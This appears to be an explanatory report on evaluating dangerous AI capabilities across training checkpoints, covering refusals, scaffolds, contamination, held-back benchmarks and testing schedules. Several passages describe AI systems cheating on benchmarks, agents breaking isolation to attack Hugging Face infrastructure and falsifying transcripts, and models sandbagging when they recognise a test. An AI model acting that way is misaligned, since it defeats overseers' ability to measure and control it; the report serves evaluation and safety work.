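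Rerunning a reference checkpoint is a sensitive check on the setup because the checkpoint's ability can't change. If its score moves, the cause is either chance or a change in the setup, such as an unnoticed software update. Suppose the checkpoint attempts 200 tasks four times each, and its chances of success are spread evenly across tasks from 0 to 100%. The difference in score between two such runs has a standard error of about 2 points, so a move from 50% to 58% would be very hard to explain by chance.

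The developer should find the cause of such a shift rather than subtract 8 points from every other score, because a faster tool may help a strong checkpoint more than a weak one. For the same reason, it helps to keep two reference checkpoints, one of them close to the current model's level, since a checkpoint that scores near zero would show almost none of the shift.

Helpful-only versions solve most of the problem with refusals, but they are separate models. The extra training that removes refusals might also change ability, so the developer should make every helpful-only version the same way. These versions can also lag behind the main model. Anthropic's expert probing and uplift trials for Opus 4.6 took longer than its automated tests, so it ran them on a helpful-only version from an earlier checkpoint. It relied on the automated scores to show that this version was about as capable as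 the released model. That is a sensible use of comparable scores, but Anthropic described its automated tests for the higher biological threshold as largely saturated. Two models can get the same score on a saturated test even if one is more capable.

The separate records show what a single percentage hides. In this invented example, three checkpoints each attempt 200 cyber tasks once:

| Checkpoint | Solved | Real failures | Refused | Unusable answer | Broken run | Score | Score on real attempts |
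|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 70 | 0 | 90 | 10 | 15% | 30% |
| 2 | 60 | 120 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 30% | 33% |
| 3 | 60 | 80 | 56 | 2 | 2 | 30% | 43% |

The ordinary score doubles and then stays flat. The success rate on tasks the model attempts rises little at first and more later, but refusals cancel out the later gain in the ordinary score. The last column can also mislead, because a model may refuse mostly the tasks it would have failed. The improvement is probably real if the helpful-only version of checkpoint 3 solves about 43% of all 200 tasks, whereas a result of 33% would mean that refusals had removed the harder tasks from the count.

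Some of these categories need judgement. If a server crashes, the developer should repeat the run. If the model uses a tool incorrectly, the mistake partly reflects a lack of ability and should stay in the score. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 sometimes kept changing solutions that already worked and introduced bugs late in the attempt. That is a failure for a fully autonomous agent, but a person using the model could have stopped it before it added the bugs.

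Sorting thousands of attempts by hand is impractical, but language models can help. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a UK AI Security Institute case study, describes an analysis of 6,390 transcripts (records of what a model did in a test) that found refusals and faulty tool use. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, recommends that developers share transcripts or test settings, which also lets outsiders check that conditions were the same.

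### A fixed setup or the best one

Testing every checkpoint with the same setup keeps the scores comparable, but it can greatly understate what a model can do. An attacker will use whatever scaffold works best, and better ones may appear after the test. Using the best available setup gives a closer estimate of the model's full ability, but if the developer improves the scaffold between checkpoints, changes in the scores will reflect those improvements as well as changes in the model.

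A fixed setup can also make a later checkpoint look weaker than an earlier one, if training in between taught the model to work with different tools from those in the test. In one of Anthropic's sabotage tests, Opus 4.6 performed so clearly below its ability that the company lost confidence in the results.

The practical answer is to run both. The fixed setup goes on every checkpoint, and the best one on a few important checkpoints and on the older ones needed for comparison. In this invented example, a better scaffold becomes available in time for the third checkpoint:

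| Checkpoint | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 2 | 28% | 38% |
| 3 | 35% | 52% |

A developer who switched scaffolds between the last two checkpoints would see the score rise from 28% to 52%. With the same scaffold at both checkpoints, the model improved by 7 points using the old one and 14 using the new one. The new scaffold also helped more as the model got stronger, adding 4 points at the first checkpoint and 17 at the last. No fixed correction could have converted the old scores into the new ones, so the developer had to rerun the earlier checkpoints. The 52% score is the relevant one for judging how close the model is to a capability threshold, because someone could get that performance from the model.

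Rescoring is easy if only the grader has changed, since the developer can grade the saved transcripts again. A new prompt, tool or token limit requires running the old checkpoints again, which is a good reason to keep the weights of several of them. Developers need to choose prompts using separate practice tasks. If they try 20 prompts on the test and keep the one with the highest score, part of the gain is luck and will disappear on other tasks.

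### How to count cheating

NIST defines cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the test is meant to measure and how its designers built it. The definition doesn't depend on intent. If a model finds the expected answer in a file it can access, its score rises even though it hasn't become better at the task.

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much the result can depend on the treatment of cheating. METR (2026) found a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It calculated the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, in three ways:

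| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | — |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

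Counting cheating as failure probably understates ability, because a model that cheated might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Suppose two checkpoints each solve 40 of 100 tasks honestly, but the first cheats on 2 others and the second on 20. Both score 40% if cheating counts as failure, but they score 42% and 60% if it counts as success. Without the cheating, the second checkpoint might have solved anywhere from 40 to 60 tasks, so its ability may have risen a lot or not at all. The developer should use one rule for the main trend and publish the whole range beside it. If the range is wide, the developer should then fix the tasks and retest both checkpoints.

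In a cyber test, a model that breaks into the grading system has failed the assigned task but has shown hacking ability, possibly more than the task required. Someone should examine such a case separately as evidence of a dangerous capability.

CAISI had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it used language models to look for cheating. It gave these models a list of known risks for each benchmark, with examples of what did and didn't count, and a general category for anything new. CAISI also advises evaluators to close loopholes, state clear rules in the task and standardise what agents may use. METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat, so even adding a sentence that forbids cheating changes the setup.

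Closing a loophole can lower scores a good deal. *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that such fixes to CVE-Bench, which tests agents on cyberattacks, reduced agents' success rates. A developer who adopts the new version during a training run therefore has to rescore earlier checkpoints.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face grew out of attempts to cheat on a benchmark. OpenAI was running ExploitGym on several models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Tests run only on release candidates would therefore not have covered it.

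*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible by mistake. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

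OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. If none of the 198 can be solved, the highest score a model can get without cheating is 78%, and a developer who assumes the maximum is 100% will misread a score in the seventies. Before testing checkpoints, the developer should remove tasks known to be broken and let agents stop without losing marks when they report that a task seems impossible.

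Communication between agents also means their attempts are no longer independent, so the usual error bars don't apply and evaluators can't tell which model was responsible for a success. In July, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced an exploit during the same incident. If a developer tests several checkpoints on shared systems, a weaker one could use what a stronger one left behind. Each checkpoint needs its own environment, which the developer should rebuild before the next batch.

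The transcripts may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined, though only on a small scale. Developers should therefore keep a second record that the agent can't access, and compare the two when a result is surprising.

OpenAI had software that monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But an alert alone is not enough. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool flagged related activity on 27 June, but staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. Under OpenAI's new rules, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that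 the alert is a false alarm. When a monitor or a person stops an attempt, the developer should record it as stopped, not failed.

Some safeguards may also change what the test measures. OpenAI later found that its ordinary ChatGPT scaffold and instructions could make models over 100 times less likely to attack the test infrastructure. OpenAI gives no figure for the effect on the ExploitGym score, but instructions that make a model more cautious might also lower its score on legitimate attacks. Isolation and outside monitoring are better suited to measuring maximum ability because they don't change the model's instructions. If the developer also has to change the instructions, it should rerun the reference checkpoint.

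Good behaviour at an early checkpoint does not justify relaxing these precautions. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the environment became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the prototype. Agents that used very large amounts of reasoning did most of the damage, so the large reasoning budgets that bring out a model's full ability may also make a test more dangerous. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* describes similar incidents in which models from Anthropic and Meta attacked real systems, including one attack during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. It notes that many of the models had their usual cyber safeguards switched off.

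### Deliberate underperformance and awareness of being tested

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It could do so if it recognised a dangerous-capability test and reasoned that a high score would lead to restrictions. If sandbagging began partway through training, the score could level off or fall while the model's ability kept growing.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, tracked something close to this across checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model. During reinforcement learning aimed at raising capability, the model became more likely to write that it was in an alignment test when it was in one, from 2% of attempts to 20.6%. On capability tests, the rate of such statements stayed at zero. But broader reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the task became more common on both kinds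 of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, which also occurred on a test where the length of reasoning hardly changed.

The zero on capability tests is only partly reassuring, because those tests were hard engineering problems on which the model had no obvious reason to do badly. On another test, the researchers told the model that scoring above a certain level would block its release, and its references to being evaluated became much more common as training went on. This did not happen when they told it that scoring below that level would block release. Dangerous-capability tests resemble the first version, because a high score can lead to tighter safeguards.

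Later training made the problem worse on this test. The model deliberately underperformed in 1.7% of attempts at the end of that stage, and the released model did so in 10.8%. If all of those attempts would otherwise have succeeded, the score would have fallen by about 9 points with no loss of ability.

Searching transcripts for suspicious phrases becomes less reliable during training. The model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be checking its work, and the researchers found these only after extensive reading. On a test about falsifying records, reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% of attempts to 2.7% by release, and misaligned behaviour almost disappeared. The researchers can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or just stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

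Anthropic checked 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of Opus 4.6 for deliberate underperformance. The transcripts came from the final model, a helpful-only version and two partly trained checkpoints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each transcript for refusals, deliberate mistakes and unhelpfulness, and a researcher reviewed the ones it flagged. Anthropic found no explicit case of deliberate underperformance.

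If the grader missed nothing, zero cases in 1,000 would put the overall rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The result is weaker evidence about the partly trained checkpoints, because Anthropic doesn't give the number of transcripts from each version, and where it had run a test on the helpful-only version, it drew transcripts only from that one. The review also depended on what the model wrote, and Anthropic acknowledges that it could easily miss subtle underperformance that the model never mentioned, though it considers this unlikely in current models.

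Anthropic compared scores on about 200 tasks across checkpoints, partly to catch such silent cases. It flagged a task when the 30th percentile of an earlier checkpoint's scores was above the 70th percentile of a later one's. If these are percentiles of single attempts, a pass-or-fail task would be flagged only when the success rate fell from above 70% to below 30%. The comparison would miss a fall from 60% to 40%, and it would also miss a model that had been holding back since the first checkpoint tested.

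Anthropic also tried to weaken the model's internal representations of being tested and of refusing, then gave it two sets of LAB-Bench biology questions. Its scores did not change significantly. This method does not depend on what the model says, but LAB-Bench was not one of the company's formal dangerous-capability tests. In a separate experiment on blackmail, the same technique reduced the model's unspoken awareness of the test but did not remove it.

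As a check, developers can pair each dangerous task with a harmless one that needs similar skills. If a model keeps improving at ordinary virology but stops improving on questions about dangerous viruses, developers should find out why. The cause may be refusals or missing training data, and testing a helpful-only version of the model can help distinguish the two. If that version refuses nothing and its harmless scores still improve faster, a short round of fine-tuning on similar dangerous tasks, with an older model for comparison, can help show whether the model already had the ability.

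## Contamination and training towards the benchmark

Giving every checkpoint the same prompts, tools and grader doesn't protect a score from what happened in training. If the model has read the answers, or the developer chose the training data by looking at the benchmark, the score can move much more than the ability does. There are four cases to keep apart:

| What happened in training | Usual effect on the score | Does ability change as much? |
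|---|---|---|
| Contamination: the model read the benchmark's questions or answers | Rises | Mostly not |
| The model practised the same kind of task | Rises | Sometimes, but it may only have learned the format |
| The developer chose data or checkpoints by their scores | Moves the way the developer wanted | Partly |
| The developer trained the model to score low | Falls | Often not, and further training may bring the ability back |

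### Contamination within one training run

When researchers compare different models, contamination can show up as one model doing far better on a benchmark than others that match it on everything else. Within a single training run, there is no uncontaminated model to compare with. The score may jump when training reaches a batch that contains the answers, and on a graph this looks just like a jump caused by a new ability.

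In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced such a jump. They took a partly trained checkpoint of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it on benchmark questions, repeating each one four times. Accuracy on those questions rose by 17 points on average. After they continued ordinary pretraining for 13% of the remaining run, 87% of the gain had disappeared, leaving about 2 points. A developer who tested at the peak might have started expensive expert trials unnecessarily, and one who reports the highest score from any checkpoint would have reported the inflated score.

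Leaked answers don't always produce a visible jump in the score. In smaller models, Bordt and colleagues found the strongest effect for questions that recurred throughout training, which would raise the score gradually, as real learning does. The effect may also persist. The team found that enough further training could erase the effect of even 144 repetitions, but *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and still found a significant effect.

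Post-training can also restore an advantage from contamination that seemed to have faded. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, continued the pretraining of four small models on 25 billion tokens. They mixed five copies of GSM8K and the programming test MBPP into the first 2 billion, and trained clean versions for comparison. The contaminated models' advantage on these tests spiked and then shrank to almost nothing. After post-training on clean data, it returned, at more than 2 points in nearly every case. The exact sizes are uncertain because the error bars leave out variation between training seeds. Still, a jump in a benchmark score early in post-training may come from test answers that were in the training data months earlier.

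Unlike outsiders, developers know what data the model was trained on between two checkpoints. If a score jumps, they can search just that data for the benchmark's text. If the search is inconclusive, they can retrain from the last checkpoint before the jump without the suspect documents and see whether the score jumps again.

### Checks for contamination

A search for identical text is the easiest check, but *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark on cheating by AI agents, notes that it misses paraphrased test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items, which also looked for near-duplicates and for tasks with the same meaning. The check did not cover the reference answers. That is reasonable for a set of training tasks, but in pretraining data the bigger danger may be a document that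 explains a solution without repeating the question.

Many solutions to hacking competition challenges are available online. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 8,361 of them, including at least one for 150 of its 658 practice challenges. Giving models these solutions as hints, with the final answers removed, raised their success rate by up to 64% in relative terms. Cybench's challenges also come from public competitions, so anyone who uses it should search the training data for solutions as well as tasks.

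Comparing scores on public and private questions can reveal a leak that the search missed. Suppose a test has 200 public and 200 private questions, assigned at random. Between two checkpoints, the public score rises from 40% to 58% and the private score from 40% to 43%. The extra 15 points are about three standard errors, so leaked answers are a likely cause. On a cyber test with 20 public and 20 private tasks, the extra gain would have to be about 31 points to be significant, so this check is of little use on small tests. Random assignment matters too, because differences in difficulty between the groups can distort the result. *Train Once, Answer All* found a significant effect for the questions with the fewest repetitions but none for those with somewhat more, and suggests that the groups were not equally hard.

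If a benchmark has no private questions, the developer can reword the public ones or change the names and numbers in them. Rewording can make questions harder, so the change in each version's score between checkpoints is more informative than the gap between the two versions at one checkpoint. A rising score on the clean questions doesn't rule out a leak, however. In Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment, supervised fine-tuning increased the contaminated models' lead over uncontaminated ones only on the leaked tests. Reinforcement learning also gave them a smaller lead on similar tests they had never seen, so part of their gain from the leak seems to have been a real improvement in ability.

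Questions written after the developer collected the training data are the safest from contamination. Recent questions can still be older than some of that data. Claude Opus 4.6's training data ran to May 2025, some months after the AIME 2025 mathematics exam. Anthropic reported a score of 99.8% on the exam and warned that contamination may have inflated it.

During pretraining, a developer can also give the model the beginning of a question and see whether it completes the rest from memory. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, did this with the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a public set of competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen model reproduced none of the problems in a newly released set. This check takes little enough compute to run at every checkpoint,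 but it detects only near-verbatim memorization.

The same team showed how reinforcement learning can raise a contaminated score. Qwen's score on MATH-500 rose even when they rewarded its answers at random, but on freshly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave a steady improvement. The researchers conclude that the random rewards helped the model retrieve memorised answers. The comparison isn't perfect, because arithmetic is a narrower skill than competition mathematics. The researchers also attribute much of the apparent gain to the model getting used to the prompt format.

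Methods for detecting leaks that happen during reinforcement learning are very new. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) reports no known earlier benchmark for testing them. It is more reliable to keep a list of every task used in training and check it against the benchmark before the run.

### Practice on the same kind of task

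Training on tasks similar to a test's can raise a model's score even if the model has never seen the test's questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) measured this effect in 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. For the same amount of pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

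The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material and tested them again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The remaining differences between newer and older models were small and not statistically significant.

Memorised answers probably don't explain the original gap between newer and older models. The researchers first ran ARC and HellaSwag without showing the answer options, and newer models had no clear advantage. Adding lettered options to the same questions produced a large gap. The newer models seem to have been mainly better at multiple-choice tests.

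After 64,000 practice examples, models also began to score above chance on MMLU with about 6% of the compute they had needed before. A sudden rise above chance during a run may therefore mean only that the training data has started to include exam-style questions.

The older models probably learned some mathematics as well as the format from the 600,000 mathematics examples. The newer models may therefore have known more to begin with, even though both reached the same level after equal practice.

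Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, developed a version of the correction that uses reinforcement learning and needs no separate practice set. The method first trains a model on one question with a known answer, then on the test's own questions without the answer key, rewarding each answer that agrees with the majority of the model's attempts. Before this training, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that developers had fine-tuned for reasoning beat the base model by an average of 27 points. Afterwards the gap almost disappeared, although a version fine-tuned on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead.

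This result should be treated with some caution because Wu and colleagues had found signs that the same base model had memorised MATH-500 problems. The extra training may have helped it recall those answers. Wang and Heckel also trained on half of MATH-500 and tested on the other half, with nearly equal results, but both halves were public. They saw a similar pattern in Llama models, so memorisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

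A developer would apply the correction to a training run by giving copies of an earlier and a later checkpoint the same practice before testing both. If the later checkpoint's lead disappears, it had probably learned mostly how to take the test. If the lead remains, familiarity with the test doesn't explain it. The practice has to be substantial, which makes the comparison more expensive.

### Does hacking practice inflate a cyber score?

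Capture-the-flag exercises, like those in Cybench, are hacking challenges in which the goal is to find a hidden string called the flag. Zhuo and colleagues fine-tuned open models on records of 486 successful attempts at such exercises. The models' scores rose by up to 9.9 points across three other sets of challenges, including Cybench. The team had removed three challenges that overlapped with the tests, so the models were not simply repeating answers to those three.

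There are good reasons to think this kind of practice inflates a cyber score. All three tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver knows that a flaw exists and what success looks like. An attacker on a real network often knows neither. A model may learn the habits of puzzle designers, which don't help elsewhere. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out that the flag verifies the result but not how the model reached it, so a model trained on successful attempts may also learn shortcuts.

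On the other hand, people use these exercises to learn real hacking. The challenges in CTF-Dojo come from an educational archive with users in 145 countries. Reading an unfamiliar program, finding a flaw and exploiting it are useful skills in an attack. Some of what a model learns from the exercises also carries over to other formats. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) reports that training a model on generated cryptography puzzles improved its performance on a different set of exercises and on a multiple-choice test.

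An attacker can also give a model practice. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that 8 GPU-hours were enough to raise an agent's success on cybersecurity exercises for school students by more than 40% relative to its starting score. Their methods included repeated attempts, better prompts and training on the model's own successes. A score measured without such practice would understate what someone with the model's weights could achieve.

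Training a model on exercises like those in a benchmark can both inflate its score and make it more dangerous. A developer should accept the score as evidence of what the model can do on such exercises, but the score may no longer relate to real attacks in the same way. If earlier models needed broad hacking skill to reach 50% and a new one needs mainly familiarity with the puzzles, 50% indicates less danger than it used to.

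To check whether practice on capture-the-flag challenges has made the model better at real attacks, the developer can run a different kind of cyber test that it left out of training, such as ExploitBench or a simulated network. If the capture-the-flag score rises by 20 points and the other score stays the same, the practice probably did little for real attacks, unless the other test is so hard that the model still scores near zero. If both scores rise, the practice has probably made the model more dangerous. The developer should leave the alert level unchanged until it knows.

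### Choosing data by its score

A developer can keep every benchmark question out of the training data and still train towards the benchmark, for example by trying many data mixtures and keeping whichever scores best. Each choice passes some information about the test into the model. Some researchers openly train towards benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a program that scores documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and keeps the top 10% of the text.

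To reduce dangerous knowledge, the developer would instead select for lower scores. Suppose its small test models score 60% on a public biology benchmark. In each round, it tries ten changes to the data mixture and keeps the one that gives the lowest score. Each change affects the model's knowledge of biology as a whole, and also how well it does on these particular questions, for example by removing a paper that answers several of them. Each effect varies between changes with a standard deviation of 2 points.

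Together the two effects have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2^2+2^2}$, or 2.8 points. The lowest of ten random draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the score falls by about 4.4 points per round. Only half of that fall comes from lost knowledge. A second benchmark on the same subject, which played no part in the choices, would show only that half:

| Round | Benchmark used to choose the data | Held-back benchmark |
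|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 56% | 58% |
| 2 | 51% | 56% |
| 3 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 43% | 51% |
| 5 | 38% | 49% |

After five rounds, the public score has fallen by 22 points and knowledge by 11. With 300 questions in each benchmark, the difference between the two falls is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. O'Brien and colleagues' data filter may have had a mild form of the problem, since its list of terms drew on sources of the WMDP questions.

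A random half of the public benchmark would not have revealed the problem as well, because removing a training paper that answers several questions would lower the score on both halves. The held-back benchmark therefore needs different authors and sources from the public one, even though this makes it harder to match the two benchmarks' difficulty.

Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest score has a similar effect, because that score is partly luck. Rerunning a multiple-choice test on the chosen checkpoint may give the same score, so checking how much of the score was luck requires different questions.

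### Training a model to score low

Developers often have good reasons to train a model to refuse dangerous requests or lose dangerous knowledge, which directly lowers its score. The lower score doesn't prove that the model has lost the ability. After circuit breaking, for example, WMDP scores soon recovered with further training.

A dishonest developer could also train a model to fail a particular benchmark to stay below a capability threshold. On a test with four options per question, a score far below 25% would reveal this, because a model has to recognise the right answers to avoid them so consistently. A more careful developer would aim for 25%. Reviewers would then need a different set of questions in another format, or a short round of fine-tuning to see whether the score recovers quickly.

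How much a hidden ability matters depends on who has access to the model. Someone who can only send prompts may never bring the ability out, but a thief who has the weights can retrain the model. A low score after this kind of training is therefore better evidence about the risk from ordinary users than about the risk from theft or an open-weight release.

### Held-back benchmarks and the cost of secrecy

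A held-back benchmark works only if the people who choose the data, rewards and checkpoints don't see its scores. A separate team can run it at a few points in training and raise an alarm if the results differ from those of the ordinary benchmarks. If the result is worrying, the developer should strengthen its safeguards. But if the developer adjusts the training data until the held-back score falls, the benchmark has become part of training, and the developer needs a new one.

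A developer can train a model on the same kind of task even when a benchmark's questions are private. Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning, and the model scored 94% on the private ones. It scored 69% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which is harder and for which it had no specific training. Keeping the puzzles private prevented the model from memorising the answers, but we can't tell from these two scores how much the training helped.

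Secrecy also makes the results harder to trust, because outside reviewers can't check whether the questions contain errors, whether they relate to real harm, or whether another model would do equally well. Reviewers already lack information about contamination. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that most models have no public figures on how much of the test data was in their training data. Outsiders can't calculate these figures without access to the training data.

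A developer can partly address this problem by publishing who wrote the held-back questions, how many there are, how often it ran the test and who saw the scores. It can also release a few harmless examples and, if the content is safe, publish the whole test after retiring it. Weapons-related questions often won't be safe to publish, so a few trusted reviewers should inspect the full test in confidence. An outside organisation can also keep the questions, but they may still end up in the developer's logs if the test runs on the developer's servers. The two sides therefore need to agree that the developer will delete those logs and never train on them.

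## From scores to a testing schedule and an alert rule

A developer needs a schedule for running each benchmark and a rule for what score triggers deeper testing. Without them, it may run even a good benchmark too late, or not know what to do when the score rises. The developer should write both down before training begins, because a team close to a release can usually find reasons to dismiss an inconvenient score.

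### Layers of tests

Attempting every ExploitGym task once costs roughly $20,000 to $31,000 at public prices. Doing this weekly during a four-month training run would cost between $330,000 and $530,000. A multiple-choice test costs almost nothing by comparison, so it makes sense to run cheap tests often and use the results to decide when to run expensive ones.

| Tests | When to run them | What a score above the alert level leads to |
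|---|---|---|
| Automated questions | Every checkpoint, or every few | Agent tasks earlier than planned |
| Agent tasks | Start and end of each post-training stage, some points in between, and after an alert | A repeat run, then expert work |
| Expert probing and trials with people | After an alert, and now and then without one | A decision on safeguards or on pausing |

OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, describes a similar division between "scalable" tests, which can keep up with frequent releases, and periodic in-depth assessments that validate them. If experts examine only the checkpoints that set off an alert, the developer will learn about false alarms but not about dangerous checkpoints that the scalable tests missed. Experts should therefore also examine an occasional checkpoint that scored below the alert level.

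Deeper tests take time, and the model may keep improving while they run. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues lasted eight weeks, and in that time a model still in training could become far more capable than the version the participants were using. Pausing training solves this but seriously delays development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how, in August 2026, the company kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations. It mainly wanted evidence about the model's behaviour and its own safeguards, but a pause would also give slow capability tests time to finish.

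### General benchmarks as cheap triggers

A developer whose models are well behind the frontier may not need expert trials yet. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for such developers, starts with inexpensive public benchmarks. Some measure general ability, such as MMLU for exam questions and HumanEval for programming. Others relate more directly to the harms of concern, such as ProtocolQA, the part of LAB-Bench about laboratory protocols.

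The developer fills in a trigger score for each benchmark, well below the scores of human experts and frontier models from early 2024. On ProtocolQA, for example, the template lists 79% for a human expert and 57.4% for GPT-4o, so a developer might choose 45%. If a model reaches the trigger on any one benchmark, the developer must begin a full evaluation of dangerous capabilities.

Prandi and colleagues found that general benchmarks contain almost no questions about cyberattacks or weapons. These benchmarks can still work here because a model that does badly at exam questions, mathematics and programming is unlikely to be good at planning a complex attack. This reasoning fails for a model with unusual training, so the template also requires that the developer has not specially trained the model on chemical or biological data.

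A high enough score on any one benchmark is enough to start the full evaluation, so a model trained heavily on hacking can still qualify even if it does badly at general knowledge. This also causes more false alarms, because the template has eight example benchmarks and a single lucky or contaminated score can start the evaluation. For a developer that has never done a full evaluation, running one too early is a fairly minor mistake.

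A developer shouldn't raise the trigger scores just because other companies have released more capable models. The early-2024 mark is useful because models at that level seemed well short of causing catastrophes, and newer models don't change how dangerous a given ability is.

Under the template, the developer does the full evaluation on the first model to reach a trigger. The developer repeats the evaluation for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated, and at least every six months. Effective compute is training compute adjusted so that more efficient training methods count as extra compute. Before scaling up a leading model, the developer must argue in writing that the next round of training won't cross a capability threshold without the necessary safeguards, and a third party must approve the argument.

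### Rules on when to test

Frontier developers began with similar intervals. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a beta from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Under the current framework, OpenAI tests models during development and before deployment, but a general commitment to frequent, scalable tests has replaced the fixed interval. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the new version, points out that the new version gives no details of the capability tests.

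The present framework also makes timely testing more important. If a model reaches the Critical level in any of the three areas the framework tracks, OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. This requirement works only if someone notices in time that the model has reached that level. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework to cover training and deployment together.

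Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. As a safety buffer, Anthropic aimed to design tests that would give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. The buffer had to be larger than the fourfold interval between tests, because otherwise a model could pass one test and become dangerous before the next.

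A 2024 revision of Anthropic's policy kept the fourfold interval, lengthened the three-month interval to six months, and called for forecasts of how much results might improve before the next full round of tests. Developers can update a forecast if progress suddenly speeds up, but they can also manipulate it more easily than a fixed number. Anthropic's current policy, in force since February 2026, centers on risk reports and safety roadmaps. Regular reports are useful to outsiders, but a developer still needs a separate rule for which checkpoints to test.

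The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lets developers choose the interval between tests. A company that signs the code describes in advance the "trigger points" at which it will run lighter tests, such as automated benchmarks. It can define these by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access to the model, how much compute the model may use when answering, or which tools it has. The company must do a fuller risk assessment before putting the model on the EU market. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and following the code is one way to show compliance.

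This flexibility is sensible, because a single interval can't suit every kind of training. But a developer could also choose trigger points too far apart to give any warning. A reviewer should check whether, in earlier runs, the relevant scores rose between trigger points by less than the gap between the alert level and the score linked to the threshold.

### Why compute intervals suit pretraining

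In pretraining, a model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly as compute grows, and it tends to drop further with each doubling. Compute within one run grows with the number of tokens read, so a developer that tests a 20-trillion-token run at every doubling would test at 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 trillion tokens. The last interval covers half the run, which is a long time to go without agent tests but manageable if tests that need little compute continue in between.

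A rule that requires a test each time total compute doubles or quadruples can miss capabilities gained through reinforcement learning. If pretraining used 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning adds 20, total compute rises by only a fifth, so neither threshold is reached. Yet the model may have learned to reason through long problems and use a command line during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* cites this kind of progress as a reason to test more often, since advances in reasoning can improve models "sometimes without major new training runs".

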